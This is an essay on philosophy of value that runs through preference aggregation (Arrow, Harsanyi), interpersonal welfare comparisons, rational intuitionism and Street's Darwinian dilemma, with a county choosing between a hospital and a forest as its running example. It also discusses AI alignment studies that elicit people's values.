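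Edelman and colleagues favour structured representations of this general sort, which they call thick models of value. In one method they describe, a language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interviewer tries to find out what each person would pay attention to in choosing a reply, for example whether it was kind or supportive. Asking people to rank possible answers might show only that they are divided, and asking them to state their values might produce slogans. The method counts these criteria as values only if they are not merely means to something else. The researchers accept that this assumes a particular view of what a value is, and they describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

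The argument from missing reasons is a good objection to treating a ranking as a full account of value, but it doesn't support the idea that value lies beyond computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe even applying some thick concepts as computation. For example, one can judge whether an action is helpful by estimating what the other person is trying to do and then checking whether the action made it easier.

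The program for the valley depends on what people put into it. It could not determine that an ancient forest is worth protecting, and if Tom had entered "the county should clear the forest, because I need the work", it would have processed his argument like any other. Someone has to judge which considerations count for or against an option. Preference theorists, who say a consideration counts if people would care about it once they understood it, could use the same diagram as defenders of value perception, who say people can see that it counts.

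## Can everyone's preferences be combined into the general good?

The people of the valley may still disagree after hearing every argument. A preference account of what is good for Ines needs only her preferences, actual or idealised. A preference account of the general good is harder to give, because its defender must explain how the residents' many rankings determine a single betterness relation. Moore's followers don't have to explain this, since they treat each resident's ranking as at most evidence of which outcome is better.

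### When majorities go round in a circle

The obvious method is to vote. Suppose the county adds a school to its list, and three residents rank the options like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurse** | Hospital | Forest | School |
| **Birdwatcher** | Forest | School | Hospital |
| **Teacher** | School | Hospital | Forest |

The nurse and the teacher prefer the hospital to the forest, the nurse and the birdwatcher prefer the forest to the school, and the birdwatcher and the teacher prefer the school to the hospital. Each resident's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. If the county votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the result.

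The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Others then studied particular voting methods, but in 1951 Kenneth Arrow listed conditions that one might expect any method to meet and asked which methods meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible combination of complete and transitive individual rankings.
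- Social ordering: the result is always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* ranks above *y* in the result.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of *x* and *y* in the result does not change unless someone's preference between *x* and *y* changes.

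Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no method meets all five.

Majority voting fails because majority preferences can run in a circle. A points system named after Jean-Charles de Borda always produces an ordering but violates independence. With four options, each voter gives four points to her favourite, three to the next, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the hospital first, then the forest, the school and a car park. Two others agree with her except that they put the forest above the hospital. The forest wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter now moves the forest to the bottom of her list, it drops to 9 points and the hospital wins, although no voter has changed her preference between the two. This may not be a fault, since a low place on her list is some sign of how little she wants the forest, but it also gives her a reason to rank the forest last even when she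 doesn't think it the worst option.

Arrow deliberately left out how strongly people prefer things. He thought there was no way to say how much stronger one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of what rankings alone miss. Peter is very rich, Paul is destitute, and a proposal to move a little money from Peter to Paul has Paul's support but not Peter's. If Paul were the rich one and Peter the poor one, Paul would still favour the same transfer and Peter would still oppose it. If the two men's rankings are the only basis for judging what is better, the transfer must be an improvement in both cases or in neither. Arrow's conditions don't require this, because they allow a method to take account of who is poor, but a pure preference account that starts from rankings can't do so.

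One way around the theorem is to limit the preferences people can have. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people always yields an ordering if everyone judges the options by the same feature, such as cost, and likes each option less the further it is from their ideal. Another way is to let voters grade each option and then to rank the options by their middle grade. But if one resident's "good" may be another's "acceptable", grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Sen showed that even utilities that measure the strength of each person's preferences don't help unless we can compare them between people.

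Someone who relies on value perception may have a similar problem. She might think that the hospital does most for health, the forest for beauty and the school for learning. If she prefers whichever of two options wins on most of these criteria, her preferences can form a circle. The philosopher Susan Hurley replied that Arrow's theorem does not apply here. Voters can change their minds, but a moral criterion can rank given options in only one way, so the method for combining rankings does not have to work for every possible combination. This seems right, though the person must still find out how much each criterion matters.

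### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi thought that choices under risk could supply what rankings leave out. He published his theorem in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He stated it in terms of preferences, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it in terms of what is better. It has three premises:

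1. The overall betterness of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. For each person, so does the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that we can represent what is better for each person with a utility function, chosen so that one lottery is better overall than another exactly when the sum of everyone's expected utilities is higher.

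Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example about two people and some fruit, which can be adapted to medicine. Suppose two patients, Ruth and Sam, can each get a cure, some relief or nothing. On each patient's own scale, a cure has utility 1 and getting nothing has utility 0. Relief has utility *r* for Ruth and *s* for Sam. Let overall utility be 1 if both get a cure and 0 if both get nothing.

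A coin toss could decide who gets relief in two ways. In the first lottery, both patients get relief on heads and neither does on tails. In the second, only Ruth gets relief on heads and only Sam does on tails. Each patient has an even chance of relief in both lotteries, so by premise 3 the lotteries are equally good overall. The first is worth half the overall value of relief for both, and the second is worth half the overall value of relief for Ruth alone plus half that of relief for Sam alone. Relief for both is therefore worth exactly as much as relief for Ruth alone plus relief for Sam alone.

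If Sam gets nothing either way, the overall ranking has to follow Ruth's good. Relief is as good for her as a chance *r* of a cure, so if *w* is the overall value of curing her alone, the overall value of relieving her alone is *wr*. By the same reasoning, Sam's relief is worth *vs*, where *v* is the overall value of curing him alone. The total is *wr* + *vs*. Since the unit of each patient's scale is arbitrary, we can build the weights *w* and *v* into the scales and add the two values.

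Greaves grants that anyone who values equality in itself has a principled reason to reject premise 3, the step with the coin. One lottery gives relief to both patients or to neither, so they end up equally well off, whereas the other always leaves one of them suffering alone.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In Savage's framework, which economists usually prefer, each person's probabilities come from her own preferences. Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasise that Harsanyi's results do not extend well to this framework. Broome's optimistic farmers show the difficulty, because they agreed to go without flood defences only because of beliefs that could not all be true.

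### Do the numbers measure welfare?

Harsanyi believed his theorem justified utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of well-being. Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that the theorem is about sums of utilities, and that nothing in it connects those utilities with amounts of well-being.

Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. If two people have 5 units each, their total well-being is the same as if one had 10 and the other had none. But their total utility is about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, so the equal outcome is better. All of Harsanyi's premises can hold here, yet the resulting view is prioritarianism rather than utilitarianism, because it gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

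Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection but still think the theorem is important, because it links attitudes toward risk with attitudes toward inequality. If everyone's utility depends on well-being in the same way, then someone who thinks a sure 5 units is better for a person than an even chance of 10 or nothing must also favour the equal outcome. If they think the gamble is just as good, they must be indifferent between the two outcomes.

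Greaves defends Harsanyi more fully. If one box is "twice the size" of another, this could mean twice the volume, face area or side length. Greaves thinks talk of amounts of well-being was just as unsettled before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose a meaning for it. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers a different defence, from Broome and Mathias Risse. He concedes that they identify a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he isn't persuaded that this vindicates Harsanyi.

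Sen believed that welfare comes in amounts that don't depend on which gambles anyone would take. In an imaginary dialogue that Greaves quotes, a character who speaks for Harsanyi asks what these amounts are, since he can't relate them to anyone's observed behaviour. The other character replies that they "reflect my introspection on the subject as do yours, I presume". This reply is close to an appeal to rational intuition, and it comes from an economist criticising a formal theorem.

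### Adding up two people's utilities

Even if utilities did measure each person's welfare, adding them would require a common scale for comparing people. Ines and Conrad, for example, have exactly opposite preferences. Conrad's scale can run from 0 to 0.5 or from 0 to 2, and either scale represents his preferences perfectly.

| Outcome | Ines | Conrad, up to 0.5 | Total | Conrad, up to 2 | Total |
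|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forest | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Car park | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The hospital is best and the car park worst on the smaller scale, but the larger scale reverses the order, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

One could require everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1, and all three options would then total 1. But this treats Ines's gain from the hospital as equal to Conrad's gain from the car park without examining either. Few people would consider them equal if she needed dialysis three times a week and he wanted somewhere to leave his van.

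Harsanyi replied that people who accept his premises must act as if they compared one person's gains with another's, even if they lack the facts to do so. That is true, but the county could act as if either version of Conrad's scale were right, and the theorem does not determine which to choose.

Combining everyone's preferences into the general good requires comparing how much people would gain, not how well off they already are. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. You would probably give it to the friend who would enjoy the concert most, who may be neither the happiest nor the unhappiest of your friends.

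### Changing places

Harsanyi hoped to get these comparisons from further preferences. He imagined a rational, sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society and would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of Makena, who prefers meat to fish, and Laurence, who prefers fish to meat. Someone might prefer eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with his. Philosophers call this an extended preference. A single ranking of this sort lets us compare one person's situation with another's and, if it covers lotteries, their gains too.

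But whose ranking should count? Harsanyi thought that everyone's extended preferences must ultimately agree, because the same psychological laws explain all of them. Broome (1993) disagrees in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*. He values knowledge, so he would rather have an academic's job, values and pay than a financial adviser's. He expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite. The same psychological laws may explain both preferences without making them the same.

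Broome traces the mistake to the mathematics. Suppose people care more about comfort and less about excitement as they age. A formula for their utility can include age, and the utility it gives a comfortable person may rise as she gets older. This doesn't mean she wants to be older, because another formula that represents the same preferences at every age may give a utility that falls. Age helps explain what she prefers, but the formula doesn't represent how she would rank different ages. Similarly, a formula that covers everyone's psychology describes many different rankings, not one that everybody shares.

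If people's extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them, and Greaves and Lederman show in a companion paper that this again raises a problem like Arrow's. They recommend methods that violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. In their 2016 paper, they argue that anyone who takes this approach must override people's preferences about their own lives, leave a vast number of comparisons undecided, or accept a strangely indirect connection between what people prefer and what is better for them.

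One could stipulate that only a properly sympathetic observer's preferences count, or that an observer who values knowledge sees something that others miss. That would restore a single ranking, but it concedes to the other side that some preferences are better guides to value than others. In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) draws a stronger conclusion. He thinks that if preferences were our only source of information about well-being, we could not compare different people's well-being at all. We plainly can, so preferences are not our only source.

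### Measuring or judging

Another answer is to measure welfare directly. If welfare is pleasure, one could count the smallest changes in pleasure that a person can notice, or perhaps find a physical measure such as the firing rate of certain neurons. This approach gives up the preference account, because a pleasure would then be good whether or not anyone preferred it. It also weakens the case for a special faculty, because if the county could measure how much each resident would gain, a computer could calculate the general good from those measurements.

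Even with the instruments, we would still have to choose which measure to use. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that counting noticeable steps gives more weight to sensitive people, since the same rise in income takes them through more steps. Health economists sometimes ask how many people in one condition would balance one person in another. This gives usable numbers, but only by assuming that benefits to different people can be added together, which is what Harsanyi was trying to prove.

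We still have to judge the gains themselves. Greaves and Lederman treat some comparisons as data that any theory must fit. If Donald gives five dollars so that a child can sleep under a mosquito net, he does so because he expects the child to gain far more than he loses. A defender of value perception can say that he simply sees this, but it is at least as natural to say that he infers it from what malaria does to children and how little he will miss the money. Even then, he has to judge that a child's fever matters more than the coffee he could have bought, and neither his preference ranking nor the child's contains that comparison.

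Anyone who accepts such judgements accepts that people know something about value that they can't derive from separate preferences. The county can still use numbers, because once someone has judged how Ines's gain compares with Conrad's, it can add the two together. The judgements may also be rough. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models them as an incomplete ordering, in which the child's gain can rank above Donald's loss even if some pairs of gains are unranked. Harsanyi admitted that he might never know whether admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoyed it as much as they claimed.

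### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) looked for values for a language model to follow. They tried to combine people's values by asking for judgements instead of preferences. Each of 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, chose one of three questions a chatbot might receive. The questions came from the Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons of the January 6 rioters.

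GPT-4 interviewed each participant and summarised on a card what that person thought the chatbot should pay attention to. It then wrote stories in which a character moves from the value on one participant's card to the value on another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the character in each had become wiser. When a majority thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that also counts indirect support. If people judge value A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the vote for A over B also helps D.

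The result was a graph with 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. Some 89.1 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought their own value ended up in a fair place. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most often expressed value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people's votes came in, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers took this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance, though it is only one value on one question.

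The lack of cycles is less impressive than it sounds, because 100 arrows cover fewer than 3 per cent of the 3,570 possible pairs among 85 values, which gives cycles little chance to form. GPT-4 also selected the pairs and was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Participants can also be happy with a process that ranks the wrong value first.

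Either tradition could claim the method. Participants judged which value was wiser, which sounds like judging what is really better. But the researchers call a value wiser if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old value to supplement it. A preference theorist could read such judgments as reports of what people want after learning more. On either reading, the arrows depend on a majority vote.

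The 2024 study did not train a model on the graph. In 2025, Edelman and Zhi-Xuan, with other colleagues, presented the interview method as an example of their thick models of value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had earlier proposed that AI systems follow norms that the people affected can agree on, with different norms for different roles, instead of trying to combine everyone's preferences. The nurse, the birdwatcher and the teacher might likewise agree to draw lots. The county would then have a fair way to choose, even if the three still disagreed about which outcome was better.

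## Can reason grasp the good directly?

Donald can use what malaria does to children to infer that a mosquito net is worth more than his coffee, but only if he already accepts that suffering is bad and that more of it is worse. If he inferred those beliefs from others, he would need a reason to accept the others. Rational intuitionists think these chains of reasons can end in claims about value that a person knows just by understanding them. On this view, knowing that agony is bad is like knowing that a triangle has three angles.

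### Price, Prichard and Ross

In 1758, the Welsh philosopher Richard Price argued that we grasp right and wrong directly through the understanding, against Francis Hutcheson and David Hume, who traced moral judgement to feeling. According to Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* (2026), Price accepted that every simple idea must come from some immediate awareness, through either the senses or the understanding, and he thought the ideas of right and wrong were simple. If "wrong" named only a feeling that certain acts cause in us, the idea would come from the senses. But Price thought that people who judge gratitude to be right perceive something true of gratitude that they could not learn from any sensation, so the idea must come from the understanding. Warm feelings often follow, but he thought we approve of an act because we see that it is right.

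A follower of Hume will deny that anyone perceives such a thing, and Price could do little in reply except ask him to examine his own mind honestly. Price asked what reason anyone has to doubt that the endless misery of an innocent being is wrong, if it appears wrong.

In the twentieth century, the Oxford philosophers H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross took up the idea. Prichard thought we grasp an obligation as immediately as we see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. Ross listed seven basic duties, including keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming others. Each counts in favour of an act without settling whether to do it. Ross thought people first notice that a particular promise binds them, then that another does, and eventually see the general principle in these cases.

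Ross did not think it was self-evident how much each duty weighs. When duties conflict, people have to use their judgement, and they can reach only a probable opinion. On his view, it could be self-evident that helping the sick counts in favour of the hospital, but not that the county should build it.

### Sidgwick's four tests

Henry Sidgwick worried that people easily mistake other things for intuitions. A well-bred Victorian could see at a glance what was polite, as clearly as he saw what was right, though the rules of politeness rest on nothing but custom. So Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, set four conditions for giving an apparently self-evident claim the highest certainty available:

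- Its terms are clear and precise.
- It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
- It is consistent with everything else one accepts as self-evident.
- Other people whose judgement one has no reason to trust less do not deny it.

Sidgwick found that most rules of common-sense morality fail his tests for self-evident truth, because they lose general agreement once they are made precise. For example, people generally agree that promises should be kept, but they disagree about whether a promise still binds if the person it was made to obtained it by lying or has since died.

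Sidgwick thought a few abstract principles did better. One is that the good of any one person matters as much as the good of any other. Another is that a rational being should aim at good in general, not just at some part of it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics* (2014) points out, these principles don't pass his tests, since an egoist denies both. They also leave open which things are good, so the county could accept them and still not know whether the forest has any value apart from the people who walk in it.

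### Moore's isolation test

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore proposed testing whether a thing is good in itself by imagining that it exists entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. In a universe that never has any patients, the valley hospital's scanners and clean beds seem worthless, so the hospital's value must lie in what it does for people. Moore thought the test would stop philosophers from treating things as good in themselves just because we can't do without them.

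Moore also used this method to argue that pleasure is not the only good. Suppose Ines enjoys a walk among the beeches. Moore would have us compare her enjoyment with a universe that contains the same amount of pleasure and nothing else, not even an awareness of trees. If her enjoyment of the forest seems much better, then seeing the trees adds to the value of the whole, even if seeing them would be worth nothing without the pleasure. He also used the method to conclude that the most valuable things we know are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty.

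The test works only if a thing's intrinsic value stays the same wherever it is. Ines's enjoyment must have the same intrinsic value in an empty universe as in a valley where her neighbours are dying because they have no doctor. Moore could say the valley as a whole is worse while her enjoyment is just as good, but someone who thinks pleasure loses its value in such circumstances will reject the test.

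It also assumes that we can imagine the thing alone, and it's hard to say what an enjoyment would be without a person who has it. Even the forest is hard to isolate, because a reader who pictures it with nobody there is likely to picture how it would look to someone standing in it. She may then be judging that the view is good, rather than the forest itself.

Sidgwick wrote that no one would think it rational to produce beauty that nobody could ever contemplate. In *Hedonism*, Moore replied that he did think it rational, though he later came to doubt his answer. Considering a thing in isolation makes the question clearer, but whoever uses this test must still judge whether the thing is good.

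In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, another chapter of the same book, Moore insisted that appearing true to us doesn't make a self-evident claim true. He believed that pleasure is not the only good because of his intuition, but he thought nothing outside the claim itself made it true or could prove it.

### Understanding and appearance

The American philosopher Robert Audi has given the most widely used modern definition of self-evidence. He calls a truth self-evident if adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it, and if anyone who believes it on the basis of that understanding knows it. Such a truth need not be obvious. One of his examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, which sounds impossible until one thinks of a woman who carries a baby for her daughter. His moral examples include the claim that if burning someone with a red-hot poker would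 cause excruciating pain, that is a reason not to do it.

The first example seems to follow from what "grandmother" and "give birth" mean, but the second is about what there is reason to do, and it is less clear that definitions could establish that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if you asked someone why she believes agony is bad, you would be surprised to hear "because I understand it". Understanding a claim is not normally evidence for it. Audi answers that adequate understanding puts a person in touch with the concepts and relations that make the claim true. Bedke worries that if moral knowledge is tied to concepts in this way, people who disagree would seem not to grasp the concepts. Yet someone who rejects a moral claim after careful thought doesn't seem to make the same kind of mistake as someone who denies that a vixen is female.

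Michael Huemer, another American intuitionist, relies on appearances instead. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, there can seem to be more whole numbers than even numbers, even after one learns that the two sets can be paired off exactly. Huemer calls an intellectual appearance of this kind an intuition. He holds that if something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it until you find a reason for doubt. He applies the same principle to sight and memory.

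Huemer's principle is undemanding, since people whom a demon deceived about everything would still be justified in their false beliefs. He therefore expects people to correct some intuitions in light of others. Someone who thinks only consequences matter may still have the intuition that it is wrong to cut up a healthy man for organs that would save five patients, and may decide that the intuition is mistaken.

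Neither account requires an extra faculty. Audi's requires only the ability to understand what a claim means, and Huemer's requires only that things seem true to people when they think about them. Neither account implies that a computer couldn't do the work, either. Another of Audi's examples is that if *p* entails *q*, *q* entails *r*, *r* entails *s*, and *s* is false, then *p* is false. A person can see this by thinking it through, and a program can check it by treating "entails" as "if … then" and running through the sixteen ways the four statements could be true or false.

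### Mackie's strange faculty

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that intuitionists needed something much odder than understanding. His argument, from 1977, runs roughly as follows:

1. Objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe, because knowing that something was good would be enough to give a person a reason to pursue it and to move her to do so, whatever she happened to want.
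2. The senses, introspection and reasoning from what they tell us could not make anyone aware of such a thing.
3. So people could be aware of objective values only through a special faculty unlike their other ways of knowing.
4. We have no good reason to believe in that faculty, or in the values it would reveal.

Intuitionists usually answer step 2 by pointing to mathematics. Nobody has seen or touched a number, yet people know there is no largest prime. If we can learn about numbers through understanding and reflection, the intuitionist says, we might also learn about value that way. Mackie found a version of this reply in Price. He thought that philosophers should be able to explain mathematical knowledge without appealing to any special insight, and that whatever they could not explain this way was suspect too.

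The comparison is a good answer to the charge that knowledge through understanding would be unique. It doesn't establish that we have such knowledge of value. Mathematicians can check one another's proofs line by line, and engineers who rely on the results build bridges that stand up. Nobody can check in either way whether affection is better than pleasure. Basic claims about value are more like axioms, which mathematicians do not prove, and some axioms of set theory remain in dispute. (Roger Penrose has argued that mathematical insight is itself beyond computation, but the reply to Mackie doesn't depend on that.)

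Numbers don't help with step 1 either, since knowing that seven is prime moves nobody to act. But an intuitionist can deny that knowledge of value has to move people. An exhausted nurse may know that it would be good to sit with a frightened patient and feel no wish to. Clarke-Doane (2026) goes further in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, arguing that knowing, as a matter of fact, what one ought to do does not settle what to do. If so, facts about value are less strange than Mackie supposed, but also less useful for making decisions.

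### Can people know about facts that cause nothing?

A related objection is about causes:

1. A person can know about something only if it has some causal connection with her.
2. Facts about value have no effects.
3. So nobody can know them.

The philosophers Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field made related objections to knowledge of numbers. Bedke reports that most philosophers now reject causal theories of knowledge, which weakens step 1. An intuitionist can also reject step 2, because one can hold that people know about value through intuition without agreeing with Moore that goodness is not a natural property. If the badness of agony is some natural feature of agony, it can have effects like any other natural feature.

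Those who side with Moore believe in independent truths about value, and they have to explain why our beliefs tend to match those truths. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, takes this to be the strongest form of the epistemological objection to their view. Suppose Ines could always name the winning numbers of a lottery in a distant town, though no news of it ever reached her. Whatever our theory of knowledge, we would want to know how she did it, and the match between our beliefs and independent truths about value needs explaining in the same way.

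### Disagreement among people who understand

A critic may doubt that they do match, since people who have thought hard about value still disagree. The argument against self-evidence goes like this:

1. If a claim about value were self-evident, everyone who adequately understood it would believe it.
2. For every claim of any substance, some people who understand it perfectly well do not believe it.
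3. So no such claim is self-evident.

Audi's definition does not imply step 1. Stratton-Lake (2016) explains in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding* that, for Audi, adequate understanding justifies belief but does not compel it. A person can understand a self-evident claim and reject it because it conflicts with her favourite theory. Step 2 is probably exaggerated. Two people who argue about boiling lobsters alive may agree that pain is bad and disagree about whether lobsters feel any. The nurse and the birdwatcher may agree that health and ancient forests matter and disagree about how much, as Ross would have expected.

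Sidgwick's fourth condition is a more serious problem because it doesn't depend on either premise. Sidgwick thought that if someone else denies what I affirm, and I have no more reason to suspect a mistake in his mind than in my own, comparing our judgments reduces me "temporarily to a state of neutrality". Moore may have had some justification for believing in the value of unseen beauty before he read Sidgwick. Afterwards he needed a reason to think that the mistake was Sidgwick's. It wasn't enough that unseen beauty seemed valuable to him, since it didn't seem so to Sidgwick.

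Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares a person who trusts her own moral intuitions to someone who picks one thermometer from a box of a hundred, knowing some are faulty. Bedke thinks this overstates the problem, because we sometimes still have reason to trust our eyes when another person reports that things look different. That is true of eyesight, but there we can usually check by moving closer or taking a measurement.

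Even one person's answers can depend on how a question is worded. In a 1996 experiment, Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill asked people about diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one. On average, participants slightly disagreed with diverting it when the description mentioned the death of the one, and slightly agreed when it mentioned saving the five. Bedke replies that the experiment measured approval, not what seemed true, and that wording effects in some cases don't make every intuition unreliable.

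Huemer himself distrusts intuitions that culture, self-interest or strong emotion may have influenced. He puts more trust in formal ones, such as the transitivity of "better than", though Rachels and Temkin reject even that. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) concluded that some arguments from disagreement clearly fail, while others raise a challenge that we have no reason to think unanswerable. The challenge is greater for claims about the value of unseen beauty, on which careful people disagree, than for the claim that agony is bad, which hardly anyone denies.

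### Street's evolutionary argument

Widespread agreement that agony is bad would be good evidence for intuitionism if the best explanation were that people can see that it is true. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, has another explanation. Her target is realism, the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of what anyone values, or would value on reflection. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

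1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Either this influence has some connection with the independent truths about value or it has none.
3. If it has none, most of our judgements about value are probably mistaken, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it has one, it must be that our ancestors left more descendants because they could grasp those truths.
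5. But that is a poor scientific explanation of what people value.

In support of step 1, Street points out that people in very different cultures think they should protect their children and return favours. Creatures who thought they should attack their children and punish anyone who helped them would soon die out. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help those who have helped them. Selection probably acted on simple inclinations that later influenced full-blown judgements, rather than on the judgements themselves, which people largely learn.

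Street compares natural selection's influence on our values to wind and tides pushing a boat that is supposed to be going to Bermuda. They might take it there, but only by luck. One could reply that people can steer by thinking carefully about their values. Street answers that this means testing each value judgement against others, which selection has also influenced.

Step 5 rests on a contrast with ordinary perception. Creatures who notice fires do better because fires burn those who don't. An independent truth that parents should care for their children has no such effect on those who miss it. Parents who believed it left more descendants because they cared for their children, and this would have happened whether or not the belief was true. Street's explanation also covers the widespread tendency to favour one's own group over outsiders. Many people now think this tendency is a mistake,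 so they can't explain it by saying that our ancestors saw it was right.

Skarsaune, who defends realism against Street, grants that the explanation in step 4 probably fails. Enoch rejects step 4 because beliefs and truths about value could be connected in another way. Suppose survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours creatures who value what helps them survive, so what they value will often be good, even though no truth about value affected their beliefs and their beliefs did not make anything good. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony.

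Enoch's explanation is open to the objection that it assumes survival is good, which is the sort of belief Street has called into question. He can answer that nobody can defend a whole way of knowing without using it, just as people rely on their eyes to find out how well eyes work. But people discovered by looking that each eye has a blind spot, so that kind of check can reveal flaws. Enoch's explanation is a much weaker test of our beliefs about what is good. Street imagines that humans had evolved more like lions, so that males felt called on to kill offspring that were not their own. Philosophers among them could assume that it is good for a male to spread his own line, observe that selection had led them to value it, and conclude that evolution had guided them to the truth. Enoch has shown how our beliefs could match independent truths, but he hasn't given us a reason to think that we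 are better placed to know those truths than the lion-like people.

Others reply that Street's argument would prove too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a seminar handout, explains that if the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, including our reasons to believe in evolution. But judging evidence well is more clearly connected to survival than independent truths about value are. An ancestor who took fresh lion tracks as evidence that no lions were nearby would have been less likely to survive.

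### An intuition that evolution can't explain?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, respond with a principle that natural selection doesn't seem to favour. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that everyone's good matters equally, but he could not show that it was irrational for a person to put her own good first. Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, explains that this kept Sidgwick from concluding that the question of what we ought to do has only one rational answer. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think evolution can resolve the conflict. They argue that selection easily explains why people believe they should favour themselves and their families, so that belief loses its authority. Selection does not easily explain why anyone would think that a stranger's good matters as much as her own child's.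 They conclude that people grasp this by reason, which evolved because it was useful in other ways and also lets people do advanced mathematics.

This is a better answer to Street than Enoch's, because it doesn't assume the truth of a belief that selection would have produced anyway. But the principle requires people to promote everyone's good without specifying what that good is. Kahane (2014) argues in *Evolution and impartiality* that this undermines the reply. If an evolutionary explanation discredits the belief that we should favour our own children, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, since creatures who didn't mind injuries would have left few descendants. If the belief about suffering can be saved, the argument against favouring one's children fails. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, also starts from Sidgwick's intuitionism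 but is more cautious, and recommends a more sceptical and collaborative way of doing philosophy.

Could someone know that suffering is bad simply by experiencing it? Street considers two meanings of "pain." If it means only a certain sensation, a patient might come to enjoy it after taking a drug, and it is hard to believe that it would still be bad for him. If it means a sensation that the person dislikes, its badness depends on an attitude, which she counts against realism. But that dependence does not seem to rule out realism. Street herself says that a realist can accept that Hitler's depravity depended on his attitudes, as long as the standard that makes those attitudes depraved doesn't depend on anyone's. Similarly, a realist could say that sensations people dislike are bad for them, and that this is true independently of anyone's attitudes. The realist would still have to explain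 how she knows this, given that natural selection would have led her to believe it whether or not it was true.

### Evolution and preferences

Selection shaped people's preferences as well as their intuitions, and how much this matters depends on what one takes preferences to be. Suppose the county consults the residents because it thinks their preferences are evidence of which outcome is better. Nearly every parent in the valley would rather save her own child than two strangers, and selection explains this preference whether or not saving the child is better. Asking more parents will not help much, because they share the same evolutionary history and any bias it produced. Informing them fully about hospitals and forests will not help either if the fault lies in what they care about.

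If preferences make things good, there is no independent truth about the good that they could fail to match. Street uses Peter Railton's theory as an example. On this theory, a long life is part of a woman's good if she would want to want it when fully informed. Natural selection may well explain why she would want it, but that gives her no reason to doubt that it is good for her, just as learning why she likes pineapple gives her no reason to doubt that she likes it. People can still make mistakes on views of this kind. On one that Street describes, someone who judges that he should favour his own group is wrong if that judgement would not survive scrutiny in the light of his other values.

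If humans had evolved like lions and still approved of killing other males' offspring after full reflection, a theory that ties value to people's attitudes would imply that the killing was good. Under Lewis's theory, we could call the killing bad, but we could not show that our attitudes are better than those humans' attitudes, just as we could not with the people who value cruelty.

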